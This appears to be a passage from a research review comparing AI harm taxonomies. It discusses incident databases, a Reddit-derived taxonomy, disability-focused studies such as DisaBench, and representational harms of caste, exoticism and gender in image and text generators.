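The paper's introduction says that members of the public reviewed the taxonomy, but the paper does not describe the review or report any resulting changes. Its limitations section says that nobody outside the working group had yet tested the taxonomy. Both statements could be true if "the public" means the volunteers who answered the group's open call, or if outsiders read the list without trying to use it. The volunteers were more varied than a team from one company, but 13 of the paper's 16 authors give a university affiliation, and all but one were based in Europe or North America.

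### 499 incidents involving generative AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, combined the two databases and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. For their first codebook, they merged the headings of Abercrombie's group with those of DeepMind's 2023 taxonomy. They added a privacy category from a third taxonomy, which another team had built from incidents. Two researchers coded the incidents and resolved their disagreements through discussion.

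The final codebook has 41 harms in 12 categories. The researchers describe only one, "overburdening ecosystems", as new to the literature. It occurs when AI-generated material floods a place meant for human work. For example, several magazines closed their online submission portals because editors could not keep up with poor AI-written stories. The coders used this heading 26 times, compared with 12 for stereotyping.

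Finding one new harm in 499 incidents could mean that the older lists were nearly complete, or that the coders fitted most cases under existing headings. They recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident, so a less familiar third harm would have gone unrecorded. When a report did not establish that anyone had suffered harm, they coded the worst case, so some of the 499 incidents are risks rather than harms. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have her dog put down, and the coders assumed that this had been the wrong decision.

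The most common specific harms were impersonation or identity theft (108), political manipulation (95), loss of intellectual property or of control over one's likeness (69), and the spread of false beliefs (68). The 12 broader categories can mislead readers who don't also see the specific harms. The largest category is "autonomy", with 178, but 177 of these are impersonation or intellectual-property cases. Only one is a loss of autonomy in the ordinary sense of the power to make one's own decisions. The heading came from the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, who define autonomy to include control over one's identity and output.

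Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a pornographic deepfake or an employee tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. This is evidence against a list that considers only users, because a warning label on a chatbot will not reach someone whose face appears in another person's video.

An earlier study of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found instead that most harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, although the earlier team also used language models to classify its incidents. News coverage may also exaggerate the share of non-users among those harmed. The researchers acknowledge that deepfakes are sensational and easy to explain. Harms that build up slowly, such as addiction, isolation and weaker critical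 thinking, may fall mainly on users. The coders recorded addiction and over-reliance once each.

### From Reddit posts to a taxonomy

People don't need a journalist to complain on Reddit, a website of topic forums called subreddits. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a team mostly from Google, built a taxonomy from such complaints in four steps:

1. They collected 5.7 million posts, dating from January 2025 to June 2026, from the 1,000 subreddits with the highest shares of posts about AI harm. They left out comments because their data captured only some of them.
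2. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, picked out about 575,000 posts on AI harm and summarised each one.
3. The model extracted an average of nearly five short concepts from each summary, such as "API token leaks", and merged similar ones until about 43,000 remained.
4. The researchers gave the model the 20,000 concepts that occurred in the most posts and told it to arrange them in two levels.

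The result was 12 categories with 47 sub-categories. The computing cost about $3,500, so other teams could afford to repeat the process. The process is also quick. After OpenAI replaced a popular chatbot model in August 2025, posts from people grieving for it rose sharply, and the researchers say the change was visible in their data within days.

When two researchers checked a sample of the posts that the model had kept, 30% were not about AI harm. The team accepted this error rate to avoid losing unusual complaints. The largest category by far is user frustration, which applies to 45% of the posts and includes many routine annoyances, such as paywalls.

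The fourth step also discards rare harms. More than half of the merged concepts were left out of the model's input when it drew up the headings, because too few people had posted about them. The selection therefore depends on how often Reddit users posted about a concept, whereas Shelby's team named categories partly by how often researchers used a term.

Experts still influenced the result. The team decided what counted as an AI harm and drew on incident databases' categories when it told the model what to extract from each post. It gave the model no existing taxonomy to copy, but the headings differ from the language Reddit users would probably use. For example, someone who has lost an account and can't reach a person at the company is unlikely to complain of "redress deficits". Rowe and colleagues say they can't tell how human researchers would have divided the same posts. They also say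 that their work in AI safety drew them towards harms that designers can fix, and that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised others.

### What the posts add to the MIT taxonomy

Two of the researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. They judged that it covered 13 fully, eight partly and three not at all: the centralisation of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Environmental harm is well documented, so the paper's claim that the method "reliably surfaces all well-documented, high-coverage" harms seems too generous. Some posts mentioned the missing subjects, but too few for the model to create a heading. The choice of subreddits may have contributed, since people who object to a data centre's water use might post in a forum about their town, where AI is a minor topic.

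The researchers also list harms that the MIT taxonomy lacks. The clearest example is grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion, which appears in about 8,500 posts. One user wrote of a discontinued model that "my grief lives in a little corner of my heart". The MIT subdomain on overreliance comes closest, but an auditor using it would check if the user had become too attached without checking if the company had given any notice. The posts suggest simple remedies, such as advance warning and a way to save old conversations.

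Another harm is the extra work that employees face when managers order them to use AI tools that can't yet do the job. A third is training models on people's data without their consent. Some users found that their opt-out had disappeared after an update.

The fourth, unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, is less clearly missing. The researchers' comparison matches it to the MIT subdomain on inequality and the quality of employment, so the problem is that the MIT category is too broad. The Reddit heading is still useful because it includes first-hand accounts from some of the data workers whom DeepMind's first taxonomies left out. Many of its posts come from forums for delivery drivers and for people paid to label data, who complain that algorithms set their pay unpredictably.

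### Slow and unreported harms

The two kinds of source differ most in who appears as the victim. Most of the people harmed in the incident databases had never used the system, while more than 70% of the Reddit posts describe harm to the person writing. Both results partly reflect how reporting works, because a fraud against a stranger makes a news story and people post about their own troubles. The table below compares how the two taxonomies treat several harms. The incident numbers are how many times the coders used each heading.

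| Harm | Li and colleagues, 499 incidents | Rowe and colleagues, Reddit taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 108 | Included under fraud and scams |
| Addiction and over-reliance | 1 each | Has a heading |
| Job loss | 1 | Has a heading |
| Labour exploitation | 1 | Partly covered by the heading on gig work |
| Loss of an AI companion | No heading; 5 under emotional distress | Has a heading |
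| Environmental harm | 2 | No heading |

Posts can therefore reveal some gradual harms that the news misses, as long as the people affected notice them and connect them to AI. Both sources cover environmental harm poorly, and the research literature covers it much better. For example, a person with asthma who lives near a power station can't easily tell how much of its smoke comes from generating electricity for chatbots.

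Reddit posts also leave out some harms. Rowe and colleagues say that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so they expect their taxonomy to under-represent harms to women, older adults, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. They did not systematically test their method in other languages, but they have released their prompts so that other researchers can apply it to forums elsewhere.

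New reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents but doesn't require any authority to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers and mainly to very large harms, and neither would cover the credit-scoring model.

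Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate when the evidence is too thin, so that nobody mistakes missing data for an absence of harm. Anyone who revises a taxonomy could follow the same rule and keep a heading for which no cases have turned up. A woman who is refused a loan and never learns that a model scored her, for example, can't report the model to a database or complain about it on Reddit. But the taxonomy will only have a heading for such a harm if someone has thought of it.

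## Disability: do the standard categories stretch far enough?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether general harm categories work for disabled people. One reviewed published research and found harms to disabled people under every sub-type in Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy except environmental harm. In the other, a Microsoft team tested language models together with disabled people, decided that general taxonomies were not specific enough, and wrote twelve categories of its own. Both studies draw on earlier research into what disabled people object to in a chatbot's replies.

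### Harmful replies that were not offensive

In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues ran 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled adults. A moderator opened each conversation by asking a chatbot for a story, such as one about a disabled person spending time with friends. The participants then questioned the chatbot themselves and discussed its answers.

The participants rarely called the chatbot's answers offensive or toxic. In one story, a man in a wheelchair couldn't cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a comedian and earned enough to buy two new legs. Neither story contains an insult, and a toxicity filter would probably pass both. The participants objected because they knew these plots from the media and from their own lives. One wheelchair user said that people in grocery shops push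 him out of their way without asking, and non-disabled characters in the chatbot's stories kept moving people about in much the same way. The participants worried most that such stories would confirm what other readers already believed.

Participants then answered a survey on whether the replies were toxic, hateful or insulting, among other things. They wanted to keep these terms but found them too extreme for most of what they had seen, and they suggested 33 more, including "violation of autonomy" and "assumptive". A rater who could only mark replies as toxic, hateful or insulting would have passed most of them. The study can't show how often a chatbot produces such replies, since the opening prompts were all requests for stories about disability and the model is several years old.

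A developer couldn't simply replace the participants with a language model. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how well AI models and disabled people identify and explain ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. The models identified some of it, but their explanations contained wrong assumptions and sounded judgmental.

### Sorting 175 harms into Shelby's categories

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) seem to favour the standard categories in their review, *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*. They searched a large library of computing research for work that mentioned disability, AI and either harm or bias, and added a few sources from other journals and non-profit organisations. They found 423 publications and kept 76, all from 2019 to 2023. Of the publications they dropped, 150 mentioned disability only in passing.

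In each paper, they looked for comments by researchers or disabled participants that connected an algorithmic system with disabled people's well-being. The papers rarely named a category of harm, so the coder had to interpret each passage. The coder first tagged it with every Shelby sub-type that might apply, then, on a second pass, either chose the central harm or split the passage into several harms. For example, the chatbot stories from the focus groups were split into two harms, stereotyping disabled people and erasing those whose disabilities are not physical.

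This produced 175 harms, which the team grouped into 48 patterns. The most common sub-type was loss of service or benefit, with 28 harms from 17 papers. For example, fingerprint readers may fail for people whose hands shake. Automatic captions can have a low share of wrong words, the usual measure of their quality, but still be tiring for deaf viewers to follow because of punctuation errors. Interpersonal harms were the largest of the five main types, with 61, and allocative harms made up only 10%. Wang and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a measure of how often harms occur, because they chose journals and conferences that focus on individual users' experiences.

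The published review has 22 sub-categories. The team merged two of Shelby's 20, increased labour and loss of service, because disabled people often suffer them together, and then added three. (An earlier draft under the same title, by Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2024), counts 24.) The additions are:

- **Inability to verify output.** A blind person who relies on an app to recognise faces can't check its answer, and may hug a stranger whom the app has mistaken for a friend.
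- **Rushed or forced adoption of assistive technology.** An institution replaces its sign-language interpreters with a cheap automatic translator. It appears to provide access, but Deaf people can no longer follow properly.
- **Legitimisation of the medical model of disability.** A system treats disability as a defect to cure. Many disability scholars hold instead that people become disabled when their surroundings don't accommodate them.

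Rushed adoption is the strongest candidate for a missing category. The translation software may work as well as its maker promised, and the harm comes from losing the interpreter, which an audit of the software would not examine. But a coder who reads the categories broadly could file this harm under loss of service. The medical model is a weaker candidate because Wang and colleagues also use it to illustrate alienating social groups, one of Shelby's existing sub-types. Their paper calls the inability to verify output a quality-of-service harm in the introduction but lists it with the interpersonal harms in the results.

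One person did the coding, and the team chose not to seek agreement because it considered conflicting readings informative. That is a reasonable way to treat testimony, but a second coder might have put the same harms under different headings. The sample also provides little evidence about chatbots. It ends in 2023, and blind people and those with low vision appear most often, in 23 of the 76 papers, largely because so much of the research concerns software that interprets images.

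### DisaBench and its twelve categories

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) started from models' failures. Specialists in red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, worked with disabled people to probe several models. The team also held five one-hour online workshops with more than 100 disabled people. Recruiting them through a disability employee network probably left out people without a job. The failures were turned into categories in five further working sessions. A category stayed only if the team could observe the harm in models' answers and the disabled contributors recognised it as a harm, so the contributors effectively had a veto.

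Some of these harms are hard to see without knowing about the disability. In one prompt, a user who feels unsafe leaving the house asks for a list of everything that could go wrong outside. A thorough list follows the request and may contain nothing false, but it also strengthens the fear of someone with agoraphobia. The team calls this behaviour reinforcement. In another case, a model told a blind cook to touch the hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

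The table pairs each of the twelve categories with the closest of Shelby's sub-types. Kim and colleagues don't publish such a pairing, and some of the pairings are debatable.

| DisaBench category | What it covers | Closest of Shelby's sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Advice that is unsafe for someone with the stated disability | Diminished health and well-being |
| Loss of socio-economic opportunities | Discouraging people from asking for accommodations | Opportunity loss |
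| Identity | Encouraging people to hide a disability | Loss of agency or control |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as objects or burdens | Demeaning social groups |
| Stereotyping and mocking | Repeating stereotypes | Stereotyping social groups |
| Erasure | Ignoring a disability where it matters | Erasing social groups |
| Allocational harms, quality of service | Worse answers after a user discloses a disability | Loss of service or benefit |
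| Pity and glorification | Treating disabled people as tragic or heroic | Stereotyping social groups |
| Behaviour reinforcement (two categories) | Strengthening harmful patterns linked to neurodiversity or mental health | Diminished health and well-being |
| Denial of human rights | Arguing, for example, that blind people should not vote | Political and civic harms |
| Digital strain | Answers so long or badly formatted that they overload some readers | Increased labour |

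All twelve categories have a plausible place in Shelby's taxonomy, so none is clearly missing. But three of them go under "diminished health and well-being". In the review by Wang and colleagues, that sub-type also covers both injuries to warehouse workers and the failure of self-driving cars to recognise wheelchair users. A tester who reads that label would not think of asking a chatbot for a list of outdoor dangers.

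The team wrote 175 prompts, of which 81 were ordinary questions and 94 tried to provoke a harmful answer, and gave them to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Four annotators with experience of disability judged the 525 answers, two to each answer, without knowing which model had produced it. A fifth person settled the 143 disagreements. Overall, 23.6% of the answers were judged harmful, ranging from 16.0% for Phi-4 to 32.0% for Llama. Even the ordinary questions led to harmful answers 13.9% of the time. All three authors were among the annotators and their employer, Microsoft, makes Phi-4, though hiding the models' names should have limited any favouritism.

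The team also ran two automatic filters over the answers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 1% of those that annotators had judged harmful, and a hate-speech classifier flagged 2%. This is the best evidence for Kim and colleagues' claim that standard safety evaluation misses subtle harms to disabled people. However, both filters are designed to detect abusive or otherwise prohibited text, so their failure doesn't show how many of the harmful answers a person using Shelby's list would have caught.

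The annotators did not always agree on what counted as harm. Average kappa was 0.31, and for pity and glorification it was 0.09, barely above chance. Kim and colleagues think disabled people really do disagree about these harms and that vague guidelines are not the cause, since annotators using the same guidelines agreed more on physical harm and stereotyping. That is plausible, although the figure for pity is based on only 33 answers. Testers can use a precise category to decide where to look and still disagree about whether a particular answer is harmful.

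### Worse answers after a user discloses a disability

People may mention a disability to a chatbot while asking about something else. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes disabled people as early and intensive users of language models, and cites research in which some of them treated a chatbot "kind of like a diary". DisaBench has 12 prompts about answers that get worse after a user discloses a disability. But it doesn't pair each prompt with the same question without the disclosure, so it can't isolate the disclosure's effect.

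*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by putting 500 questions from ten subjects to five open models, with and without each of 26 disclosures. In one conversation, the user asked how to make JAWS, a screen reader, read computer code properly, then asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price options. The model explained what an option is, compared it to an insurance policy and gave no equations, though it offered to go through the mathematics. When the question about JAWS was left out, the model derived the equation step by step. The user had not asked for anything simpler, and a screen reader can read out properly formatted equations.

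The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 to measure such losses across all the pairs. Lost mathematical notation counted for 45% of the score, lost rigorous content for 30%, lost technical terms for 15%, and a drop in words such as "therefore" for 10%. The average score was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.39.

This doesn't mean that disclosure removed a third of the content. The notation and terminology parts of the score can't go below zero, so an answer with more equations than its counterpart doesn't offset one with fewer. The models also produced only one answer per condition, and two answers to the same question differ somewhat, so the average would be above zero even if disclosure had no effect. The useful baseline is the score for two answers written without disclosure. In conversations like the one about JAWS, the earlier exchange might also have made the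 answers chattier, whatever its subject. Replacing it with an exchange about a printer would show whether the disability mattered.

The human ratings are better evidence, because the raters could have preferred either answer. They chose which of two answers gave better access to knowledge, and in 82.4% of trials they picked the one given without a disclosure. How far this generalises depends on which pairs they saw. The effect also doesn't occur every time. A user who had mentioned writing code by voice, and then asked how a class of blood-pressure drugs works, got an answer as technical as the one given without the disclosure.

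*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested 21 models and found that, depending on the model, between 23% and 57% of questions mentioning a disability got a lower quality score than their neutral versions. This may not be further support, because the questions mentioning a disability may be harder. In the paper's example, the neutral question is how parents can support children's education at home, and the other is how they can support children with vision impairments, which needs a different answer. The second question tests what a model knows about disability, whereas the Black–Scholes question is the same for everyone.

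### Which category would have caught it?

Several standard categories fit the Black–Scholes case, but the tests they suggest would mostly miss it.

| Standard category | How it fits | Likely test | Would the test find the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of service: loss of service | The user gets a less complete answer | Compare error rates between groups | Probably not, since a simplified answer can be correct |
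| Quality of service: increased labour | The user has to ask again for the mathematics | Count how many attempts users need | Yes, if some of the test users mention a disability |
| Representational: stereotyping | The model may treat blindness as a sign of weak mathematics | Ask for descriptions of blind people | No, because the answer never mentions blindness |
| Allocative: opportunity loss | The user may do worse at work | Check decisions about jobs or loans | No, because the model makes no such decision |

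The harm therefore fits under an existing category, loss of service, but that category is too broad. Its heading doesn't suggest the test needed to find the harm, which is to ask the same expert question twice, mention a disability in only one version, and compare the depth of the answers.

A skilled tester might still find this harm. Changing one detail of a prompt is a common way to look for bias, and someone who already does this for gender could easily add disability. But many would choose simple questions or measure the wrong thing. In the Black–Scholes pair, a standard readability formula rated the simplified answer only 2.4 school grades below the full one, while the density of mathematical notation fell by a factor of forty. A tester relying only on the standard list would probably not have looked for this harm, and might have missed it even when looking at both answers.

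DisaBench's own heading, "Allocational harms, quality of service", isn't much clearer. It comes under the broader heading "Representational Harms", so this one harm is labelled with the names of all three standard types. Only the definition mentions disclosure. Adding a similar definition and a pair of example prompts under loss of service could give the standard list most of the benefit.

### How far the two studies agree

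Wang and colleagues tried to classify previously described harms, and Shelby's categories are mostly broad enough for that. The categories are too vague for Kim and colleagues' purpose, which was to find failures in models. Kim and colleagues make a similar point, calling Shelby's taxonomy a useful general framework that doesn't turn disability-specific harms into something testable. The two studies are therefore compatible on this point.

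They don't settle whether the standard list is complete. Wang and colleagues had reason to add at least one heading, for rushed adoption, and DisaBench couldn't have found that harm by sending prompts to a model. It is also unclear how much of DisaBench's success comes from its list. An experiment could recruit testers who know little about disability, give half of them Shelby's descriptions and the other half DisaBench's definitions and example prompts, and have disabled judges assess what each group finds. If both groups found about the same, DisaBench's success would be due to the people in the workshops, and giving their list to other testers would achieve little.

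## Caste, culture and gender: harms that researchers had to name anew

Most of the harms in the disability studies fitted an existing heading, even if a tester would struggle to find them from that heading. But Sourojit Ghosh, a researcher at the University of Washington, concluded that existing taxonomies had no adequate term for two harms that Indian users saw in pictures from an image generator. He called these harms exoticism and cultural misappropriation.

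### What 25 Indian users saw

*Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a study that Ghosh led with Pranav Narayanan Venkit and Sanjana Gautam. In late 2023, the team held five focus groups with 25 Indian adults, 17 of whom used generative AI several times a week. The participants suggested prompts, and the researchers ran the most common ones through the image generator Stable Diffusion in front of them, producing four pictures each time. The researchers asked participants what they thought of the pictures and whether they would show them to a foreigner as a good representation of Indian culture.

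When the prompt was a middle-class Indian family, the women all wore sarees, while many of the men wore Western clothes. When participants then asked for Indian people in Western attire, most of the women still wore sarees. They asked for Indian women in suits and got only sarees. "Do they not have the concept of women wearing shirts and pants at all?" one participant asked. Asking for a woman from South Bombay, one of the richest areas in India, produced much the same poor-looking women as asking for an Indian woman.

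Ghosh defines exoticism as the "overamplification or overrepresentation of specific features or qualities of a culture", often at the expense of accurate detail. Cultural misappropriation means putting details from one culture or subculture into a setting where they don't belong. For example, the pictures of Indian dance showed postures from Odissi, an eastern style, with ornaments that Odissi dancers don't wear. Pictures of an Indian breakfast showed food from several regions on one plate.

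The saree can illustrate how exoticism and cultural misappropriation differ from stereotyping. If a user asks a model to depict an Indian woman and it always puts her in a saree, the model is stereotyping, because it fills a gap in the request with an assumption. If the user asks for a suit and the model still produces a saree, the harm is exoticism, because the assumption overrides the request. It is cultural misappropriation if the user asks for a saree and the model produces a southern one draped in a northern style.

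Ghosh doesn't always keep to this distinction. His definition of exoticism doesn't mention overriding a request, and he applies the term to pictures of an Indian market that participants found too colourful, although nobody had asked for a less colourful one. The name "misappropriation" is also slightly misleading, since the word usually means that outsiders have taken something. A tester who read only the heading might look for foreigners in Indian dress and overlook cases like the breakfast.

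The study had no Muslim participants and only one from Northeast India, so it offers little evidence of how members of those groups would judge the pictures. All the prompts were in English.

### The same test in other countries

A model that draws a saree when someone asks for a suit may just be bad at following instructions. A comparison in *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) helps to rule this out. The researchers asked Stable Diffusion for 25 pictures per prompt of people from 16 countries cooking, hiking, working and doing other everyday things. They then measured how closely these resembled pictures of a person from the same country with no activity specified. A score near 1 means that specifying the activity made almost no difference to the pictures.

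The average score was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for 13 other countries, including India, Egypt and Mexico. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88. Its people appeared shirtless and in face paint whatever they were doing, and Egyptians appeared on aeroplanes wearing the headcloth of the pharaohs.

The score reflects the background as well as the clothes, though the researchers also inspected the pictures. They chose the three Western countries because image generators were known to do well with them, so the results don't show how well the generators would depict people from countries such as Poland or Japan.

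The best evidence of exoticism comes from a smaller test. The model drew caps when the team asked for Americans wearing caps, but it drew feathered headgear when they asked for Indigenous Americans wearing caps. The model could draw caps, so its association between Indigenous people and feathers must have overridden the instruction. The test also shows that exoticism can affect minorities in rich countries.

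### Castelessness

Caste is a hereditary system of social rank, mainly in South Asia and among emigrants from there. Brahmins, Kshatriyas and Vaishyas are the high castes. Shudras rank below them, and Dalits (whom others used to call untouchable) and Adivasis (India's Indigenous peoples) rank lowest. Vaghela, Jackson and Sengers (2022) use "castelessness" to describe how high-caste people can present themselves as having no caste, while people of lower castes remain marked by theirs.

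In *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images of "a person from India" and 100 for each of eight caste labels, then repeated this with "at work" added to the prompts. The table shows the average similarity between the caste-labelled images and the unlabelled ones.

| Label | Similarity to a person from India | Similarity when both are "at work" |
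|---|---|---|
| High-caste | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Brahmin | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Kshatriya | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Vaishya | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Low-caste | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Shudra | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Adivasi | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Dalit | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Adding a high-caste label changed the pictures much less than adding a low-caste one. In pictures of people at work, Indians with no caste label usually sat at a desk with a laptop or notebook, as did most people with high-caste labels. Nobody with a low-caste label did, and they were shown laying bricks, carrying water or sweeping streets instead. Many lower-caste Indians do work on farms or as labourers, so some of these pictures are realistic. But across 800 pictures with low-caste labels, Ghosh found nobody in a collared shirt.

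The score of 0.37 for Dalits probably exaggerates the effect of caste. In 81% of those pictures the model drew a group of people, often apparently at a protest, and a group looks different from a portrait regardless of caste. The pictures of Dalits at work showed one person each, so their score of 0.44 is the fairer figure. It is still the lowest in its column.

A word like "Vaishya" could also score high without any link between the default Indian and high caste, if the model hasn't learned the word and it has no effect on the pictures. That can't easily explain the gap between "high-caste" and "low-caste", which are equally plain English. No Dalit or Adivasi participants judged the pictures, which is a weakness of the study. Ghosh, who belongs to a relatively privileged caste, interpreted them himself.

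Castelessness fits Shelby's sub-type "erasing social groups", since lower-caste people are missing from the default pictures. But an American tester who starts from that heading might miss this harm. She has to decide which groups to check, and may not think of caste, which few American anti-discrimination laws mention. If she does, the obvious test is to ask for a picture of a Dalit. The model draws Dalits, so they seem not to have been erased. Looking at the default picture alone wouldn't help either, because she couldn't tell the caste of the Indian man at a desk. To find the harm, she would have to compare the default picture with those for each caste label.

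Ghosh suggests that Indians who study image generators are more likely to be high-caste, so they may see people like themselves in the default pictures and find nothing wrong.

DeepMind's old heading "exclusionary norms", which the MIT team dropped, would have been a better guide because it covers narrow norms that are treated as general. AIR 2024 names caste, but as a protected characteristic in its list of discriminatory activities, so it would more naturally lead to tests for insults or unfair decisions.

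### Earlier warnings

Sambasivan and colleagues raised the general problem before Ghosh did, in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). Drawing on 36 interviews and an analysis of how organisations in India deployed algorithms, they argued that fairness research was Western in the groups it compared, its values and its methods. They also warned that making models fair by local standards could be merely cosmetic when the people affected are far removed from those who build them. If so, adding caste to a checklist would do little for a Dalit who has no way to challenge a decision.

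*AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri et al., 2023) reports on focus groups in which people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh discussed image generators. Some images left out or misrepresented the participants' cultures. Asked for a house of worship, two models drew Western-looking churches. Asked for Heer Ranjha, the lovers of a Punjabi folk tale, another model drew what looked like a monarch or warrior. Participants also recognised tropes from film and television, such as dusty cities where everyone lives in a slum, and named exoticisation as one of them.

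The literature on image generators already included the complaint that Western media exoticise South Asia. Ghosh showed that the pattern persists when users try to correct it, and proposed exoticism as its own category.

Qadri's study also supports his explanation of why castelessness is easy to miss. The Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed that the pictures presented Indians as the typical South Asians, but the Indian participants did not.

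### From pictures to stories

All these findings concern pictures, and Ghosh's come mainly from a single model, Stable Diffusion. They may not apply to text. A picture of a whole person has to show some clothing, even if the user never mentioned it, while a story can describe a woman's day at the office without saying what she wore. An assumption may therefore appear in a model's pictures but not in its text.

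The best evidence on text comes from Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *TALES*, who studied stories set in India. They first showed stories by GPT-4 to nine people in focus groups and 15 in individual surveys, all from one Indian academic institution. The researchers grouped the participants' complaints into seven categories:

- **Cultural inaccuracy:** a wedding guest wears jewellery that only the bride and groom would wear.
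- **Unlikely scenario:** a whole city puts up decorations for one wedding.
- **Cliché:** every South Indian household drinks filter coffee.
- **Oversimplification:** "Kolkata fish curry" stands in for the name of an actual dish.
- **Factual error:** a character visits a market that doesn't exist.
- **Linguistic inaccuracy:** the story uses the word for an uncle to describe an aunt.
- **Logical error:** a Father Thomas serves as the priest at a temple.

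The team then hired 108 annotators from 71 parts of India, each of whom marked five stories set in a place they knew. The 540 stories came from six models and were in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The annotators found at least one problem in 88% of the stories, with an average of 5.4 problems per story.

The 88% includes spelling mistakes and faulty logic, so it is less alarming than it sounds as a measure of cultural harm. English stories averaged 0.8 cultural inaccuracies each. Stories in the languages with the least training data averaged 0.4, partly because the models included fewer cultural details. Those stories had about four times as many problems in total as the English ones, but most of the increase was in linguistic errors. Only one annotator read each story, and the study had no stories set in Western countries for comparison, so it can't show that models treat Indian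 cultures worse than others.

Bhagat and colleagues also turned the annotators' corrections into 1,683 quiz questions. The models answered about 77% correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. A model may therefore answer correctly that a dish isn't served at weddings and still include it in a story about a wedding. A quiz would miss many of these errors, and so would a fact-checker who looked only for false statements. For example, a city could be decorated for one wedding, but a reader from Pune would see from that detail that the writer doesn't know the place.

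Some of what Ghosh found in pictures clearly occurs in text too. The clichés in the TALES stories resemble the sarees and bright markets in the pictures, and the misplaced jewellery resembles cultural misappropriation. But TALES didn't ask the models to avoid the clichés, so it can't show whether they would persist despite such a request, and that persistence is what separates exoticism from stereotyping. It also didn't compare stories about Indians of unspecified caste with stories about people of each caste, so it can't show whether the models treat high caste as the default. Ghosh cites studies in which language models expressed negative views of Dalits, but that is a different harm.

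### Gender beyond men and women

Tests for gender bias often compare how a system treats men and women. When Ghosh had ChatGPT translate into English from six languages with gender-neutral pronouns, including Bengali and Turkish, he found many errors that such a test would catch. For example, ChatGPT used "he" for an engineer and "she" for a nurse. But when translating from English into Bengali, it also turned the singular "they" into a plural pronoun. A comparison of men and women would miss this error because it affects people who are neither.

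*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) reports a survey of nonbinary people about where language models might harm them and how severely. Respondents worried that a site might guess someone's gender from their name and then use the wrong pronouns. They also worried that systems which link information about a person across contexts could "out and/or deadname people". Outing someone means revealing, without their consent, that they are transgender or nonbinary, and deadnaming them means using the name they had before they transitioned.

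A binary gender-bias category hides this second harm almost completely. Suppose a school's chatbot answers parents' questions about teachers, one of whom changed her name when she transitioned. The chatbot correctly links an old newspaper article to her and gives a parent both names. A test might show that the chatbot links records equally well for men and women, and so no bias, even though making it more accurate would out more people.

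A privacy audit might also miss the harm, because it comes from connecting two names that were already public rather than from leaking a secret. The survey establishes that this risk is plausible but doesn't show how often it happens.

*I'm fully who I am* (2023) introduced TANGO, two sets of prompts for measuring whether a model's text fails to affirm the gender of transgender and nonbinary people. With such prompts, a tester can give a model the start of a passage about someone, let it continue, and check whether it keeps using that person's pronouns.

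In *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) used surveys and focus groups with experts from the transgender and nonbinary community to build a taxonomy of harms from language models' responses. They also suggest ways to evaluate each kind of response, but have so far demonstrated these on only one task and a few of the harms. The taxonomy is therefore better evidence of what the community wants developers to check than of how models perform.

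The image findings on gender resemble those on caste. Ghosh found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of an unspecified "person" looked most like its pictures of a man and least like its pictures of "a person of nonbinary gender".

### A proposed taxonomy for India's poor

Atmadeep Ghoshal, a doctoral student at King's College London, and Martim Brandão, an assistant professor there, have proposed a taxonomy that would focus mainly on poverty, which none of these studies does. In their proposal on Manifund, a website where people seek funding for projects, they argue that existing work on marginalised communities has concentrated on ethnicity and sexuality, mostly in the West, and has paid little attention to people excluded chiefly because they are poor.

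The researchers plan to spend six months with urban informal workers, farm labourers and slum residents, and hold workshops with more than 100 of them in local languages. Participants would identify the harms, sort them and decide which matter most. The researchers would then turn the results into tests for language models, covering uses such as deciding who is eligible for welfare.

So far this is only a proposal, with no findings, and the project had no dedicated funding when the researchers posted it. They asked for £2,000 to pay participants and £2,000 for venues, travel and accommodation, which seems very little for six months of fieldwork, and they list insufficient funding among the most likely causes of failure. Until there are results, nobody can tell whether the harms would need new headings. Even a finished taxonomy might not enter the MIT repository, which excludes documents about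 a single location.

### When is a sub-type enough?

These researchers could be seen as only subdividing existing categories, so the table compares each case with the closest of Shelby's sub-types and classifies it by the four kinds of omission.

| Harm | Closest of Shelby's sub-types | Kind of omission | A test that could find it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
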